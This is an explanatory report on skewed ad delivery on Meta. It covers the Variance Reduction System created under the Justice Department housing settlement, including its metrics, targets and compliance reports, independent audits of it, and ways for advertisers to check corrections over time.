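The Meta test was small, with each campaign running for one day on a $5 budget. The researchers caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, as the agency's results confirmed. They present budget splitting as evidence that a correction cheaper than VRS is possible, but do not claim it is the best one. They credit Gelauff and colleagues with testing a more sophisticated version in 2020.

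### Why employers, landlords and lenders cannot split by sex

American employers, landlords and lenders have a strong reason to correct skewed delivery because anti-discrimination law covers their ads. But platforms do not let them target people by sex, even to balance an audience. Meta places special limits on housing, employment and credit ads if the advertiser is based in the United States or the ads target the country, according to its guide *Advanced targeting*, updated in June 2026.

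The ban exists because employers can use the same setting to include women or to exclude them. ProPublica reported in 2018 that Facebook let job advertisers target only men. An employer that wanted to split its budget equally would run one campaign for men and another for women, while an employer that wanted no female applicants could run only the campaign for men. The campaign for men would have the same restriction in both cases, and an employer that began with two campaigns could later pause one or cut its budget. Forbidding the setting prevents this abuse without requiring the platform to judge each employer's motives.

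This protection also prevents a well-meaning employer from correcting skew in the most direct way. If Meta's software shows an ad for a lumber job mostly to men, the employer cannot reserve half the budget for women. The state agency could do so because its ads promoted a public service, which the ban does not cover.

In July 2026, Meta also began requiring outside advertising tools to state whether Advantage+ audience is on when they create housing, employment or financial ads with constrained targeting (*Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26*, 2026). Advertisers must now choose deliberately between automatic and manual audiences, but they still cannot target these ads by sex.

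A platform could split the budget on the employer's behalf. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta already divides budgets automatically in ordinary campaigns and estimates users' race for VRS. Meta could set aside money for each group without letting the employer choose or remove groups. Instead, it built VRS to adjust bids within a single campaign.

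## Meta's Variance Reduction System

The Variance Reduction System (VRS) came out of a lawsuit over housing ads. In August 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of violating the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing ads. The Justice Department later took over the case, and in June 2022 it filed a complaint and an agreed settlement on the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the case as the first in which the federal government challenged algorithmic bias under the Act.

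### Why the settlement covered delivery

Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Meta had already barred housing advertisers from selecting people by age or sex and required any area they targeted to have a radius of at least 15 miles. These rules covered only ad creation, so a landlord could include everyone in a city and the platform could still show the ad mostly to one group. Ali and colleagues' housing ads had reached audiences with different racial mixes despite identical targeting.

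The complaint challenged delivery as well as targeting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement as They Implement*, the complaint alleged that Meta used information related to sex and race to predict which ads were relevant to which users. This made the people who saw a housing ad differ from those eligible to see it. Meta denied wrongdoing.

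Removing sensitive data from the models would not have been enough to prevent skewed delivery. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a technical paper on the VRS, Meta describes removing inputs such as self-reported sex from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads, but acknowledges that competition between advertisers and differences in people's interests can still skew delivery. The settlement therefore required Meta to change who sees the ads and let it choose the method.

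The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a system that would bring the audiences of housing ads closer to the eligible audience by sex and estimated race. Meta also had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their customers. The change to delivery mattered far more than the civil penalty, which was $115,054, the legal maximum.

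The settlement did not state how large the improvement had to be. The two sides had until December 2022 to negotiate targets, and the settlement would lapse if they failed. They agreed on targets in January 2023, which extended court oversight to June 2026.

### Estimating the eligible audience

The VRS is a control loop. It repeatedly compares an ad's audience with a baseline and adjusts the bids to reduce the difference.

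The baseline is the eligible audience, which is slightly narrower than the target audience. It includes everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's apps in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to how many ads they saw. Suppose an eligible audience contains 1,000 men who each saw 100 ads in the past month and 1,000 women who each saw 150. Women are half of the people but 60% of the baseline, because they received 150,000 of the 250,000 impressions.

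This weighting makes the baseline reflect how often Meta has a chance to show an ad to each group. The baseline is still a forecast, because the people who open the apps next week may differ from those who opened them last month.

For the figures it reports under the settlement, Meta estimates the make-up of the eligible audience from a sample, usually of about 6,000 people. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviews Meta's compliance, found that the sampling did not favour any group.

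Meta takes people's sex from their profiles, but it does not ask American users for their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines a person's surname with their postal area. For each racial group, the method multiplies two numbers from census data:

chance of the group, given the surname × share of the group's national population that lives in the area

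It then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. In a simplified example with two groups, suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The person's postal area is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching postal-area figure gives a ratio of 1.2 to 0.6, so the estimated chance that the person is Black is 1.2 out of 1.8, or 67%.

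Meta uses four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other. It assigns a person to a category when the probability that they belong to it reaches 50%. It leaves people out of the race figures if it doesn't know their postal area or if fewer than 100 adults live there.

These estimates can be wrong for individuals, and the errors can affect the measured skew. When Guidehouse tested the cut-off on artificial data, raising it to 60% lowered the average measured difference from 5.63% to 5.41% for ads with at least 300 impressions, although part of the change may have come from noise Meta adds for privacy. The cut-off therefore seems to matter only slightly, but the test does not show how often the method assigns people to the wrong group.

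### Measuring the variance

Once an ad is running, the VRS counts its impressions in each group and compares their shares with the baseline. The settlement calls the difference the variance, which is not the same as the variance used in statistics. For each ad,

variance = ½ × Σ |delivered share − eligible share|

The sum covers all the groups, and the vertical bars make a shortfall count the same as an excess. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would remove the variance. Dividing by two avoids counting that tenth twice, as both the men's shortfall and the women's excess.

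The formula works in the same way for race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 12% | 18% | 62% | 8% |
| Difference | 8 points | 2 points | 12 points | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12%.

Meta updates these counts only after a batch of impressions, because a change after a single impression could reveal the sex or estimated race of the person who saw the ad. It then adds a random number to each group's count. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to infer anything about one person from the totals.

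The noise matters most for small ads. Suppose Meta counts impressions in batches of 15, and the noise in each batch typically changes a group's count by about five. The errors partly cancel as the batches accumulate. After 150 impressions, the typical error is about 16 impressions, or 11% of the total. After 15,000 impressions, it is about 158, or 1%. The system can also adjust its bids 1,000 times for the larger ad, compared with ten times for the smaller one. Meta uses the batch size of 15 as an illustration and has not published the real one.

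### Adjusting the bids

The VRS makes no changes during an ad's first batch. After that, whenever the ad enters an auction, a model predicts whether showing it to the user would reduce the variance. The system then multiplies the advertiser's part of the auction score by a fixed number, but does not change the ad quality rating.

The model receives a numerical summary of the person's past behaviour on Meta's apps and a record of which groups the ad has under-served so far, but not anyone's sex, age or race. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta's engineers trained it. They raised bids in a simulation and scored each resulting impression +1 if it went to an under-served group and −1 if it went to an over-served one. The model received only the total for each batch, with noise added.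 Without the noise, a total of +5 in a batch of 15 would show that ten impressions went to under-served groups, but not which ten they were. Over many batches, the model learned which patterns of behaviour tended to raise the total.

To balance an audience by sex, the model therefore has to learn which behaviour is more common among women or men. Ordinary delivery can also learn this. Meta accepts that the summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, but says they also reflect many other influences.

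The system has one model for sex and another for race, and it raises the bid only if both recommend it. The increase is large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. Another version lowers the bid whenever it does not raise it, by enough to put the ad at the bottom of the auction about 85% of the time. The size of the adjustment does not depend on the size of the variance.

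Suppose the software would normally bid $10 per 1,000 impressions to show a landlord's ad to men, and the best rival bid is $14, so the ad would lose. If men are under-served and the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the bid rises to $15 and the ad wins. In a second-price auction, the landlord then pays about $14 per 1,000 impressions, when the software would normally have paid no more than $10. This leaves less of the budget for other impressions.

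Meta points out that such multipliers do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on the other ads in the auction. This is true when the ad would have won the auction anyway, but with a higher bid it also wins auctions against stronger competition.

Timmaraju and colleagues tested the system for two weeks on live ads. The version that only raised bids cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids cut it by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The reductions were even larger in simulations, which did not fully reproduce real auctions.

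### The targets

The Justice Department and Meta set targets for the proportion of housing ads whose variance had to stay within 5% or 10%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For example, the proportion of ads with more than 1,000 impressions that had to stay within 10% for sex rose from 82.6% in April to 91.7% in December. The final targets appear in a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023):

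| Measure | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These targets leave some room for skew. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad still meets the 10% limit when 60% of its impressions go to men. Nearly one in five ads can miss the limit for race, and by any amount.

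Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse checks Meta's calculations using totals that Meta supplies for each ad, and has found in its periodic reports that Meta met the targets. However, Guidehouse does not run test ads or receive information about costs. Imana and colleagues point out that this limits its ability to check whether the totals are right.

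### An independent test

In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues ran the six ads from their budget-splitting test with and without the VRS. They switched it on by declaring an ad to be a housing ad, and left it off by omitting the declaration. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare these and may reject any that are undeclared.

The researchers compared 36 pairs of ads, 18 for race and 18 for sex, and ran each ad for a day on a $20 budget. Every ad received at least 1,100 impressions, above the 300 at which the settlement's targets begin to apply. The researchers targeted the two ads in each pair at different groups of people to keep them from bidding against each other, so differences in competition could have affected individual pairs.

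The researchers also needed the make-up of the eligible audience, which Meta does not reveal, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads with the VRS switched on. The resulting baseline was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% male and 55% female.

This method is partly circular, because the researchers assumed that the VRS works and then measured how close the VRS ads came to their own average. If the VRS had always missed Meta's real baseline in the same direction, they could not have detected the error.

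Two other findings make the estimate more credible. When the researchers checked how many people on their lists Meta could match to an account, the matched audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male, close to the estimated baseline. The audiences for a Black hair product ad and a golf ad, which would normally be very different, also clustered around the same average, which should not have happened if the VRS had done nothing.

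For race, the variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS, so there was less to correct. The test therefore provides much stronger evidence that the VRS reduces skew by race than that it reduces skew by sex.

Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Because the budgets were equal, these figures largely measure the same loss. The budget-splitting test suggests that a correction need not reduce reach this much.

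The housing label may not completely isolate the effect of the VRS. Meta also removes some inputs from the prediction models for housing ads, so predictions for the labelled ads may have been less accurate. This could have contributed to the higher cost or the change in audience. An outside researcher cannot switch off the VRS and the removal of inputs separately.

### Job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, but the settlement's targets apply only to housing. To see whether the system worked equally well for them, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again with each label:

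| Label on the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the job and credit versions stayed above 10%, the threshold used for housing. Unlike the exact variance, the shares in the table do not depend on the estimated baseline, and they suggest the voluntary version corrected much less of the skew.

The test covered only one ad, shown to three groups of people, and the ad did not offer a job or a loan. Meta might treat real job ads differently or apply a looser target to them. It has not published targets for these ads, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result is a failure or what Meta intended.

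### How an ad can meet the target without reaching more people

The variance is calculated from impressions, not the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the extreme example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women receive 100 impressions each, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is half men and half women, even though the ad has reached only one woman.

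The target also allows levelling down, which means reducing the better-served group's access without improving anyone else's. Suppose an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, once each, from an eligible audience that is half men and half women. If the platform cuts the number of men reached to 400, the variance falls from 10% to zero, even though no more women see the ad.

Something similar happened with the hair product ad. In four of its six comparisons, the VRS version reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The test shows that levelling down can happen, but not how often it happens with housing ads that under-serve Black users, because the hair product ad would ordinarily have gone disproportionately to Black women. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the correction not reduce an ad's total impressions.

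Measuring race and sex separately can also hide skewed delivery across combinations of the two. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, who all see equal numbers of ads. If an ad goes only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers, its variance is zero for both race and sex, even though no Black men or white women have seen it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, criticises the VRS for not addressing discrimination against such combinations of traits. The VRS also has no targets for other characteristics the Fair Housing Act protects, such as disability and religion.

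### Large and small ads

The targets count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could in principle meet them while the ads with the most impressions remained skewed.

The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues estimated what share of impressions those ads could account for, using a sample of about 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024. The ads received 1.3 billion impressions, most of which went to a small number of ads. If the 19% were the ads with the most impressions, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.

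This calculation shows what the targets permit, and there is no evidence that Meta exempted large ads. Political ads may also differ in size from housing ads. The Justice Department has stated that the VRS runs on all housing ads. Large ads should be easier to correct because the system has more batches to learn from. The targets are also stricter for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, but that threshold is so low that medium-sized and very large ads fall into the same category. Imana and colleagues recommend setting separate targets for ads of different sizes and checking whether the ads that miss the limit are unusually large.

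### Meta's case for the design

Meta has a reasonable argument for using the eligible audience as its baseline. It restricts how housing, job and credit advertisers can target people, so these advertisers have less room to discriminate deliberately in choosing a target audience. The baseline still reflects the advertiser's choices, so an estate agent in Ohio does not have to show its ads to people in Texas. Delivery also doesn't affect who fits the advertiser's settings, so skewed delivery cannot change the target audience in a way that masks the skew. However, past ad viewing affects how much each person counts.

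The VRS corrects skew whatever its cause. Researchers had trouble separating the effects of price and predicted interest in earlier experiments, and Meta also considers the causes hard to distinguish for an individual ad. A system that corrected only "unfair" skew would have to determine the cause for every campaign.

Correcting all skew also means overriding some accurate predictions. Meta gives the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models. An accurate model would show them fewer physics jobs, which could help preserve the difference in interest. But Meta also asks whether an even distribution makes sense when one group is much less interested, since the extra ads may displace ads that group would find more useful.

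Meta also deliberately designed the system to use totals instead of individual data on race. It did so on the advice of privacy and civil rights experts, and accepted that this would make the correction slightly less effective. Imana and colleagues question how much the added noise protects privacy, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can make the same estimate of race. They also note that the noise makes Meta's figures harder to check, because an outsider cannot tell whether a discrepancy comes from noise or from bias.

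### Whether advertisers want a matching audience

An employer that wants equal numbers of male and female applicants may not get them by splitting ad impressions evenly between men and women. Suppose an ad receives 10,000 impressions among men and 10,000 among women, and that 0.2% of men's impressions and 0.1% of women's lead to an application. The employer gets 20 applications from men and 10 from women. At these rates, women would have to receive two-thirds of the impressions for the numbers of applicants to be equal. If the eligible audience were half men and half women, the VRS would treat that distribution as skew and push delivery back towards equal shares.

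A landlord with one flat to let may not care who sees the ad, as long as a suitable tenant applies soon. For this landlord, the VRS mainly adds to the cost of advertising. This is not a decisive objection, because the settlement was meant to protect people looking for homes, and any saving without the VRS could come from not showing them the ad. The added cost does raise the question of who should pay. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could share it with advertisers by changing how it sets prices.

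Matching the audience that sees a housing ad to the eligible audience may not serve home-seekers well if the eligible audience is unrepresentative. A landlord who advertises within 15 miles of a mostly white suburb will probably have a mostly white eligible audience, and the VRS will preserve that mix. To reach Black families in the city beyond that radius, the landlord would have to widen the target area.

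## Whether corrections hold over time

Each ad in the independent test of the VRS ran for one day. A correction that works for a day can still fail over months or years. The software may start using other data that carry the same information, prices and customers may change, the platform may drop the setting, or a legal duty may expire.

### Removing sex and age from the data

In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. The two sides settled a year later, and Facebook agreed to change its Lookalike Audiences tool. An advertiser gives this tool a list of people, such as its customers, and the tool finds other users who resemble them. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which found similar users without considering their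 age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or zip code.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the new tool produced less skewed audiences. They used New York voter records to make lists of 10,000 people, each with a known proportion of men. They gave each list to both tools, asked each for an audience equal to 1% of the American population, and showed both audiences the same plain ad for Google's search engine.

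| People on the list | Audience with Lookalike Audiences | Audience with Special Ad Audiences |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | More than 99% men | More than 95% men |

The results for age were similar. With either tool, a list of people aged 18 to 24 led to an audience with an average age of about 22, and a list of people aged 65 or over led to one with an average age between 57 and 63.

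These figures describe the people who saw the ad, so they include the effects of both the tool and ordinary delivery. For example, a list that was half male led to a Lookalike audience that was about 70% male. But delivery should have affected both tools similarly, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone.

A calculation shows how software can find women without knowing anyone's sex. Suppose that half of a population are women, and that 60% of women and 20% of men follow a page. Three-quarters of the page's followers are then women. If a second and a third page have the same pattern, and among people of the same sex following one page does not change the chance of following another, women make up 90% of the people who follow the first two pages and 96% of those who follow all three. A platform has far more than three such clues, and the 2019 settlement also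 let the new tool consider people's profession and field of study, which often differ between men and women.

An employer could easily reproduce the make-up of its workforce this way. When Sapiezynski and colleagues gave Special Ad Audiences a list of Facebook's own employees, the resulting audience skewed heavily toward men aged 25 to 34. Balancing the list did not solve the problem, because delivery added its own skew. With an audience balanced by age and gender, an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went mostly to young men, and one for supermarket jobs went mostly to middle-aged women.

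The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, which restricted the information the tool could use but not who ended up in the audience. For housing ads, the 2022 settlement made Meta withdraw Special Ad Audiences and meet targets for the makeup of the audience.

### Changing prices and customers

A correction that uses fixed numbers can become outdated even if nobody changes it. The dancewear shop could show its ad equally often to men and women by spending $714 on women and $286 on men, as long as 1,000 impressions cost $20 for women and $8 for men. Suppose other shops bid more before Christmas, and the prices rise to $30 and $9. The same budgets now buy about 23,800 impressions among women and 31,800 among men, so men receive 57% of the total.

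A value rule can become outdated too. The shop's 90% cut in its bids for men was right when a man's click was a tenth as likely as a woman's to lead to a sale. If the shop starts selling boys' shoes and 2% of men's clicks then lead to a sale, compared with 5% of women's, the right cut becomes 60%. If it kept the old rule, the shop would lose many of its new customers and might never find out.

Setting the platform to optimise for purchases avoids some of this, because the software keeps learning from new sales. The VRS also keeps adjusting, since it compares each ad's audience with a baseline while the ad runs. Such corrections should last longer than fixed settings, but there is little evidence about how much longer.

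Very few published studies have followed a correction for more than a few weeks. The state agency's original Google campaign leaned towards men throughout its 31 weeks, but its split budgets ran for only six weeks. The children's clothing company's male audience more than doubled within months, which shows that audiences can shift quickly, but the company was not testing a correction. Wernerfelt and colleagues looked at purchases six months after their week-long experiment, so they measured the lasting effects of one week's ads, not whether the advantage would recur in a later campaign.

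The longest public record of a correction is the series of VRS compliance reports from January 2023 to August 2024. No comparable record seems to exist for value rules, budget splits or exclusions.

### Viewers who ask to see fewer ads on a topic

Viewers can also try to correct delivery. Facebook introduced a "See less" setting for ad topics in 2021. It told users they would get fewer ads about a topic they had marked, and that "advertisers can't target you based on an interest in it". People may use the setting to avoid ads that distress them, such as dieting ads for someone with a history of disordered eating or ads for baby products for someone who has lost a pregnancy.

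Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, tested Facebook's "See less" setting with 201 users in early 2024. They assigned 110 people to parenting and 91 to body weight control, and collected the ads each person saw in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, they asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic, and 46 people did so for parenting and 28 for body weight control. The others changed nothing and served as the control group.

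The setting did not significantly reduce the number of ads about either topic. It was also less effective for some people whose age and gender made them likely to have experience of the topic, and who may therefore have the most reason to use it.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. At the start, 141 of the 201 participants had not seen any ads on their topic, which left little for the setting to reduce. The researchers asked these participants to visit the websites of relevant advertisers, such as companies selling parenting products, and in the last round repeated the request to those who still had no such ads. The visits imitated ordinary browsing but also gave Facebook new reasons to show the ads. Participants shared their last set of ads only about a week after changing the setting, and Facebook had promised fewer ads "soon" without giving a date.

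Castleman and Korolova suspect that the setting was designed for an older way of choosing audiences. When an advertiser selects "parenting" as an interest, the platform can leave out anyone who has marked that topic. But an advertiser who lets Advantage+ find the audience might not select any interest. The setting then has nothing to block, and the software can still show a pram ad to someone who behaves like people who buy prams.

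Facebook's explanations of its ads fit this account. When participants saw ads for local businesses, most of the explanations mentioned no specific location, so the advertiser's choices alone could not have determined who saw the ad. But the researchers did not test the setting before Advantage+ existed, so it may never have worked well. No later test appears to have been published.

If opting out has no effect on automated delivery, the advertiser also keeps paying for impressions that upset people and are unlikely to sell anything. A shop may not expect this if it assumes that people who dislike its ads can opt out and that it will then stop paying to reach them.

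### When the platform removes a setting

A correction lasts only as long as the platform supports the setting it depends on. Meta has removed placement exclusions from most campaign types, and its automated campaigns no longer let advertisers cap their spending on existing customers. Advertisers that relied on either setting have to find a substitute, which is usually weaker.

Platforms sometimes remove targeting settings to protect people. Castleman and Korolova note that Meta withdrew thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, under pressure from privacy rules, civil rights settlements and concern about political ads. Having fewer categories makes it harder for a landlord to exclude a group deliberately, but the delivery software then determines more of the audience and can introduce skew of its own.

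### Twenty months of VRS reports

The VRS had stronger support than an ordinary setting because a court could enforce it. Meta had to report every four months on how many housing ads met the targets, and Guidehouse checked the calculations. If Meta missed the targets twice in a row, the government could start a dispute process that might end in court.

The table shows the percentage of housing ads that stayed within each limit on variance. It covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) described to the court as the vast majority of housing ads on Meta.

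| Limit | January–April 2023 | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 | Target since December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 89.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 77.2% | 82.3% | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.7% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 61.0% |

Meta met the targets in all three periods, and its results kept improving after the targets stopped rising. It beat the 10% target for estimated race by 1.3 percentage points at the end of 2023 and by 4.5 points by the summer of 2024, which is some evidence that the correction was not fading.

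However, part of the improvement could come from changes in what landlords advertised or whom they targeted, because each period covers different ads. The figures also come from a time when Meta knew that someone was checking the system, and they depend on totals that Meta supplied.

The reports also describe a fault in the measurements. To estimate an ad's eligible audience, Meta's software was supposed to draw a sample of 6,000 people. In data from late November and December 2023, about one sample in ten contained fewer than three-quarters of the people requested. Meta had designed the software to raise an alert when more than one sample in a hundred fell that short. According to Guidehouse, Meta discovered the problem while looking into the results of the outside review.

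The small samples show that a monitoring system also needs someone to check it. Guidehouse estimated how far they could have inflated the results and concluded that Meta had still met the targets. By the summer of 2024, Guidehouse found that at least 99.9% of samples reached three-quarters of the requested size.

The privacy noise also makes readings for individual ads unreliable. In its first review, Guidehouse had Meta process the same artificial data 30 times, with new random noise each time. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its audience never changed. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse. A regulator can still learn something from thousands of ads together.

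### The VRS after June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The court, the Justice Department and Meta do not appear to have said publicly whether the VRS continued, changed or stopped after that date.

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page about the case, dated 21 January 2025, lists five compliance reports, the last covering May to August 2024. Reports were due every four months, so about five more should have followed before oversight ended, but none seems to be public.

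ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of changes to companies' web pages, compared the 28 June and 1 August 2026 versions of Meta's page on housing, job and financial ads. Meta had changed two of the page's 39 sentences and added or removed none. This suggests that Meta still treated these ads as a special category, but the comparison does not show how Meta delivered them.

Meta's promises in its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice included running the VRS, keeping Special Ad Audiences away from housing advertisers and paying for an outside reviewer. The Department could enforce these promises only during the agreed term. If the term ended on schedule, Meta's obligations under the settlement ended too.

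The Fair Housing Act still applies, however. The government's promise not to bring another case over the same matters was due to expire on the same day, so Meta could face a new lawsuit if its later ad delivery broke the law. This gives Meta a reason to keep some form of correction, but it doesn't show that Meta has done so.

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, as Austin (2023) had announced on its behalf in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. The end of court oversight therefore did not change Meta's obligations for these ads, and outsiders have to run their own ads to find out whether the system still works.

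### Ads and countries outside the VRS

A correction for one type of ad may not extend to similar ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, tested college ads, which the VRS does not cover. They paired for-profit colleges that had many Black students with public colleges that had many white students. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. All the colleges offered online, part-time degrees, and most accepted the great majority of applicants.

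When the pictures and text were neutral, Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users. The difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs, and the skew grew when the researchers used pictures and text like those the colleges use themselves. Meta also showed ads for three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action from the US Department of Education over predatory practices to relatively more Black users. Seeing more ads for these colleges is probably a harm to those users rather than an opportunity.

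The VRS targets also apply only to impressions in the United States. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch users. Later that year, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, concluded that Facebook's delivery of job ads indirectly discriminated by sex. Both cases drew on test ads run by the campaign group Global Witness.

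Neither decision is legally binding, and neither body tested a correction. The test ads predate the decisions, so they are weak evidence about how Facebook delivered job ads in 2025. But the decisions show that regulators elsewhere were still dealing with a problem that Meta had begun to correct in the United States two years earlier.

### How an advertiser can check a correction

An advertiser does not need access to the platform's software to find out whether its own correction still works. It can follow five steps:

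1. **Record a baseline.** The advertiser notes the make-up of the actual audience, the price of impressions and the cost of a sale over several ordinary weeks. It also notes the settings in use, and whether the figures count people or impressions.
2. **Check the actual audience regularly.** It compares the same figures with that baseline every week or month.
3. **Keep a holdout group.** It withholds the ads from a random part of the target audience to measure how many sales they cause.
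4. **Decide in advance what will trigger a review.** Otherwise it is easy to explain away each small change.
5. **Test again after any major change.** This includes a new objective or product, a large change in budget, and the platform's removal or redesign of a setting.

The trigger should allow for chance. Suppose the dancewear shop reaches 2,000 people a week, and 20% of them are usually men. If each week's audience were a random draw, the standard error of the male share would be

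√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 2,000) = 0.9 percentage points

A trigger of two standard errors in either direction would give the shop two or three false alarms a year, while a trigger of three would give it about one every seven years. Real audiences vary more than random draws because prices and rival ads change from week to week, so the shop should base the trigger on how much its own figures have varied. If the male share typically moves by about two points, a review at 26% would be reasonable.

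The shop should also keep comparing new figures with the original baseline. If the male share rises from 20% by one point a month, it will reach 26% after six months, even though no week looks very different from the one before.

If an advertiser's pictures include children, one sexual comment should trigger a review. Waiting for a statistically significant result would expose the children to more such comments.

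### What a holdout group costs

Holdout groups are more expensive than checking reports. In the earlier hypothetical lift test, withholding the ad from 100,000 people lost about 100 sales, and the estimate was still rough. A small shop would have to combine several months of data, and might still learn only whether the ads had a large effect.

A holdout group also shows whether the ads cause sales, but not whether the correction is the reason they do. The shop could test this by randomly dividing its target audience and using the correction in only one part, with a holdout group in each. Wernerfelt and colleagues used this design to compare two campaign objectives.

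Keeping an uncorrected version also helps explain a change. If men's share rises in both versions, prices or predictions have probably changed for everyone. If it rises only in the corrected version, the correction may have weakened. The jewellery maker should not use this method, because the uncorrected version would show a child's picture to the men she is trying to avoid.

### What audience reports leave out

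Reports on the actual audience can look the same while the ads become less useful. Suppose 85% of the dancewear shop's audience are women in both January and June, but between those months the software shifts the ad from new prospects to past customers. The audience report would not change. With the figures from the earlier example, recorded sales would rise fivefold, while sales caused by the ad would fall by two-thirds. The shop could detect that fall only by using a holdout group.

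The reports also leave out some traits. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so in their test of college ads Imana and colleagues had to infer it from voter records and viewers' locations, as earlier researchers had done. This method works only where public records include race. It also measures how Meta delivers an ad to a specially built list, which may differ from how it delivers the same ad to a shop's usual target audience.

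For some traits, no such records exist. The jewellery maker's report showed that most of her audience were men, but it could not have shown which of them had a sexual interest in children. Keller and Valentino-DeVries learned more only by looking up individual men who had responded, and most people who see an ad never respond to it.
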